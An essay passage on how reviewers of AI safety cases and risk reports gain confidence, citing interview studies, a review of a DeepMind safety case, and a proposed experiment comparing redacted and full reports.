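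More detail can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, psychologists and students read a patient's case history in four stages and answered the same questions after each one. Their accuracy stayed below 30%, but their average confidence rose from about 33% to 53%. Safety reviewers do a different job, and some details clearly help them. But a reviewer who feels more certain after reading 200 confidential pages should ask which of those pages a careless developer couldn't have written.

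Most of the evidence about professional reviewers of safety arguments comes from outside AI. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. All 19 had used some kind of independent or peer review, but only five described checking the argument step by step. Twelve had searched for "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might fail. One said that the first such search at their organisation found about 25 problems that earlier safety cases had missed, about 12 of which were hard to fix.

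Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of methods that express confidence in a whole argument as a number. One objected that the result combines a lot of very uncertain information and doesn't justify the effort. Barrett and colleagues similarly didn't find the output directly useful and published no scores, although weighing the evidence made them look at it from different angles. Likelihood ratios are therefore probably best for comparing particular pieces of evidence, such as two test results, and much less reliable for judging an entire company.

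Reviewers also struggle with poor explanations. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), writers of assurance cases may assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do, and reviewers may then have to extract the argument from the documents before they can assess it. A confidential appendix full of technical detail could easily make this worse.

Barrett and colleagues lacked context when they reviewed DeepMind's safety case. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They couldn't tell what counted as severe harm, which Google employees would use the model, or whether "model" included the tools and memory around it. DeepMind could probably have put most of this information in a public document.

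To guard against their own biases, they set out to show that the system wasn't safe, worked individually before discussing their views, and wrote three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion. They also looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. These included the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

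The Knight Capital example does not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which required losses above $1 billion or large numbers of casualties. The reviewers also criticised DeepMind for departing from a framework that Bloomfield had helped develop. Some of their objections therefore depend on whether a reader accepts that framework, but their points about missing context hold either way.

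There is very little direct evidence on how much detail reviewers of AI systems need. Barrett and colleagues studied one safety case with one team. Diemert and colleagues recruited from their own professional networks and asked participants to describe what they did, but didn't test them. METR dropped several objections after Anthropic answered its questions privately, so details can change a reviewer's mind, but outsiders can't tell whether those details made METR's judgment more accurate. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by putting ten known flaws in a risk report, giving some experts the redacted version and others the full one, and counting how many flaws each group found.
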